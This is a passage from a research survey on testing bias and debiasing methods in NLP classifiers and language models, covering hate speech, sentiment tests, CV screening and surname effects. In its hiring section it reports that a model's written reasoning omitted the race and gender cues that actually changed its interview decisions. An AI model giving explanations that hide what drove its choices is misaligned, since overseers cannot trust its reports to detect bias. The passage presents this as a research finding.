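| Hate speech on Stormfront → on Gab | False alarm differences (lower is better) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Toxic tweets → other toxic tweets | AAE tweets not flagged (higher is better) | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| Biographies → coreference | Advantage on stereotypical sentences (lower is better) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

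The hate speech scores add up the gaps between the false alarm rate for each identity term, such as "Muslim", and the overall rate. They improved by about 40% compared with direct training. But at least 70% of that improvement also appeared without debiasing, so most of it came from training on more hate speech. Debiasing directly on the second dataset worked far better, with scores of 3.8 and 4.2.

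The dialect result is better evidence of transfer, since training on the first set of tweets without debiasing made almost no difference. Debiasing directly on the second set did not help, because it lowered the share of AAE tweets that the classifier left unflagged to about 77%.

Transfer from biographies to coreference is the hardest of these cases because both the task and the text change. Training on the biographies made the coreference program more stereotyped, probably because the profession task rewards a model for linking professions with pronouns. Debiasing undid about half of this increase, which still left the program slightly more stereotyped than if it had never been trained on the biographies. The margins of error are around one point, so even the estimate of half is uncertain.

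Debiasing on combined datasets sometimes worsened the results. One version of a model debiased on both Stormfront and toxic tweets scored 21.3 on the Gab data, compared with 12.4 for the same training without debiasing. Freezing the encoder after the first task did not reliably preserve the gains. In the dialect test, freezing it reduced the share of unflagged AAE tweets from 81.2% to 64.8%. The usual test, which freezes the encoder, may therefore give the wrong idea of how a debiased model will behave after fine-tuning.

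### Ten tasks and combined groups

*Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP* (Lalor, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested debiased models on ten tasks, including detecting hate speech, classifying the sentiment of patients' posts about drugs, and predicting people's anxiety or numeracy from their writing. In four of the five datasets, people reported their own gender, age or other traits, so those labels don't rely on guesswork as Moji's dialect labels do.

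The study also looked at intersecting groups, such as older women with low incomes. A classifier can treat women and men equally on average, and older and younger people equally, and still do badly for older women. One of the study's scores is the largest gap between any group's true positive rate and the overall rate. The table gives this score for BERT before and after Context-debias. The combination with the most traits has two to five, depending on the dataset.

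| Task | Gender alone: before | Gender alone: after | Widest combination: before | Widest combination: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Sentiment of patients' posts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Numeracy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| "Thinking" personality type | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Average over all reported tasks | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.153 | 0.149 |

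For the widest combinations, debiasing improved the score on four tasks, worsened it on three and left it unchanged on three. Predictive accuracy hardly changed. Lalor and colleagues conclude that current methods don't effectively reduce bias on these tasks.

That conclusion is limited because Context-debias targets gender, and there was very little gender bias to remove. The large differences appeared only when the researchers added traits such as age, race and income, which the method was not designed to handle. A method that targets all of these traits might do better.

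Combining traits also produces smaller groups, so chance may account for more of the largest difference between them. Splitting the 6,805 texts in one personality dataset by five two-valued traits gives an average of about 210 per group, and only some of those count towards the true positive rate. Chance is much less likely to explain the hate speech result, because that dataset has over 83,000 tweets and only three traits.

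### Different tests for "sentiment bias"

Moji compares errors on tweets in two dialects. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) also tests for bias in sentiment analysis, but it varies the person mentioned instead of the dialect. Its 8,640 sentences come from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". The person could be "my mom" or "my dad", or have a first name common among African Americans or European Americans. An unbiased system should predict the same intensity of emotion whoever the person is.

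This test covered 219 entries to a competition in which systems rated the intensity of an emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. Most showed a statistically significant bias, though the differences were small. Of the 46 entries that predicted anger, 21 gave consistently higher scores to sentences about women and 13 to sentences about men. The average differences in these two groups were 0.01 to 0.02.

The other 12 entries showed no significant gender bias, but their scores changed more when the person's gender changed, by about 0.04 on average. The changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Because the test detects a consistent preference for one gender, a system that reacts strongly but inconsistently to gender can pass.

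The Equity Evaluation Corpus doesn't include correct sentiment scores, so it can't measure accuracy. A system that gave every sentence a score of 0.5 would show no bias. Every sentence is also in simple standard English, so a system could pass while misreading most tweets in African American English. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that they didn't examine differences in accuracy on text written by different groups.

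Moji groups tweets by who wrote them, so it would probably miss the bias in a system that rates a sentence as angrier because it mentions Jamel instead of Adam. Several competition entries used vectors from pre-trained models such as DeepMoji, the usual encoder for Moji, so the same vectors could be biased both by who wrote a text and by whom it mentions.

| Test | Groups | What it compares | What it would miss |
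|---|---|---|---|
| Moji | Dialect of the author | Errors in classifying mood | Reactions to the people a text mentions |
| Templates | People the text mentions | Predicted intensity of emotion | Poor accuracy on dialect |
| Patients' posts | Age and gender of the author | Errors in classifying opinions | Bias by race or dialect |
| Text by language models | People the text is about | Sentiment of what the model writes | Errors in reading other people's text |

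Reducing bias on one of these tests is not evidence of progress on another unless someone has measured both. Anyone making a claim about "sentiment bias" therefore has to name the group and say whether its members wrote the text or appear in it.

### Language models that screen CVs

Developers increasingly prompt a language model for a decision instead of training a separate classifier. They can try to reduce bias by adding an instruction to the prompt. Earlier studies found that this works well for hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still works with realistic prompts.

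In one experiment, models received real CVs from the information technology sector, with only the name changed to suggest a different race or gender, and were asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The simple prompts contained little else. The realistic ones added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

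With the simple prompts, interview rates in the four open models tested differed between groups by no more than about 2 percentage points. When the prompts included details about Meta, the difference for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, and racial differences of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the difference, but it came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10%. So the gains from the instructions did not hold in realistic settings, and a developer could not have foreseen this from the simple test.

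The differences always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected the company's diversity statements were the cause, but removing them had little effect. On the biographies, by contrast, classifiers miss women in mostly male professions such as surgery. A profession classifier's gaps therefore don't reliably predict even the direction of a chat model's bias in hiring.

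The models' explanations did not help detect the bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal vectors, which worked much better. For each layer of the model, they averaged its vectors for texts about each of two groups, such as men and women. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction $u$ of length 1. Let $b$ be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. The edit moves every vector $v$ to that midpoint:

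$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If men's vectors average 3 along this direction and women's average 1, every vector ends up at 2. INLP's projection would move them all to 0 instead. In early trials, the Gemma-3 models no longer gave valid answers when the position was set to 0.

The researchers found the directions using short invented scenarios, then applied them to the real CVs and realistic prompts. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network. Accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell by less than half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models.

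This is good evidence that a debiasing edit can carry over to different text and prompts. It is weaker evidence about different tasks, since the scenarios already included hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks also report that Nguyen and Tan's earlier edits to two smaller models cut racial bias by about half but generalized poorly to other prompt templates. The data also doesn't show which candidates deserved an interview, so nobody can calculate a TPR gap. The test is closer to De-Arteaga and colleagues' experiment with swapped pronouns, because it compares decisions about the same person under a different name.

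### Strong associations, small effects on decisions

A model can also associate a group with high status without using that association in its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on eight models, using Chilean surnames. In Santiago, some surnames are concentrated in wealthy neighbourhoods. The study compared ten of these elite surnames with ten common ones, and with ten rare ones to check whether the models were merely reacting to unusual names.

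In the association test, each model divided 100 points between outcomes of higher and lower status, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Seven of the eight models gave the higher-status outcomes significantly more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The difference ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, the one model where it was not significant, to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All eight models gave these outcomes more points for elite surnames than for rare ones.

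To measure decisions, the study used 192 invented profiles of people applying for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each model scored the same profile with different surnames. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was within 0.10 standard deviations, the limit set in advance for treating it as practically zero. The results for the other three were too imprecise or too close to that limit to tell, but none showed a clear advantage for elite names.

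Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and Abdullah X calls the estimate imprecise. The individual models are better evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had two of the strongest associations but almost no effect on decisions, so a developer choosing between models by association score would have rejected them for a bias that barely affected their decisions.

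The comparison with blind applications also showed that Qwen 3.7 Max gave the same profiles lower scores with a surname than without one, whether the surname was elite, common or rare. A test that compares only groups of names would have missed this problem.

The profiles are tidy, however. Each has four relevant qualifications, and in the main test the prompt states how much each should count. Some other prompts left out the weights, but the study did not test the effect of adding ordinary details about an employer. Karvonen and Marks found little bias under similarly clean conditions and much more after adding such details. The profile study shows that a model's associations can differ from its decisions, but it leaves open how the same models would handle messier applications.

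### What a test over several tasks should include

To test whether a method works beyond one task, researchers should keep its settings fixed after the first task. If they retune it on each new task, the results show only that it can work there with new labels. At least one further task should use a different kind of text and decision, and it shouldn't resemble the method's training data. MABEL's lead on inference shows how much such a resemblance can help.

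Every additional task needs an untreated baseline. If the debiased model was first trained on an earlier task, the comparison also needs a baseline trained on that task without debiasing. Otherwise, the improvement on hate speech would look like successful debiasing when most of it came from the additional training. If developers will fine-tune the encoder, the test should fine-tune it too.

Papers should report the results for each task separately, including the size of the gaps and the accuracy for each group. An average over profession classification and coreference would hide an improvement on one and a decline on the other. For combined groups, papers should also give the number of people in each.

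Intrinsic scores are worth including if they measure the same association as the task, using words or texts from that task. Showing that an intrinsic score predicts bias on the task requires many models, or many versions of one model with different amounts of bias. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The studies of whole language models used only 5, 8 and 19.

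A test of a model that answers in words should present the same decision in several realistic prompts, including some that demand a choice between good candidates. It should compare the model's decisions, because the explanations can omit what changed them. It should also set in advance how small an effect counts as negligible, because a result that is not statistically significant may come from a fair model or from too few CVs.
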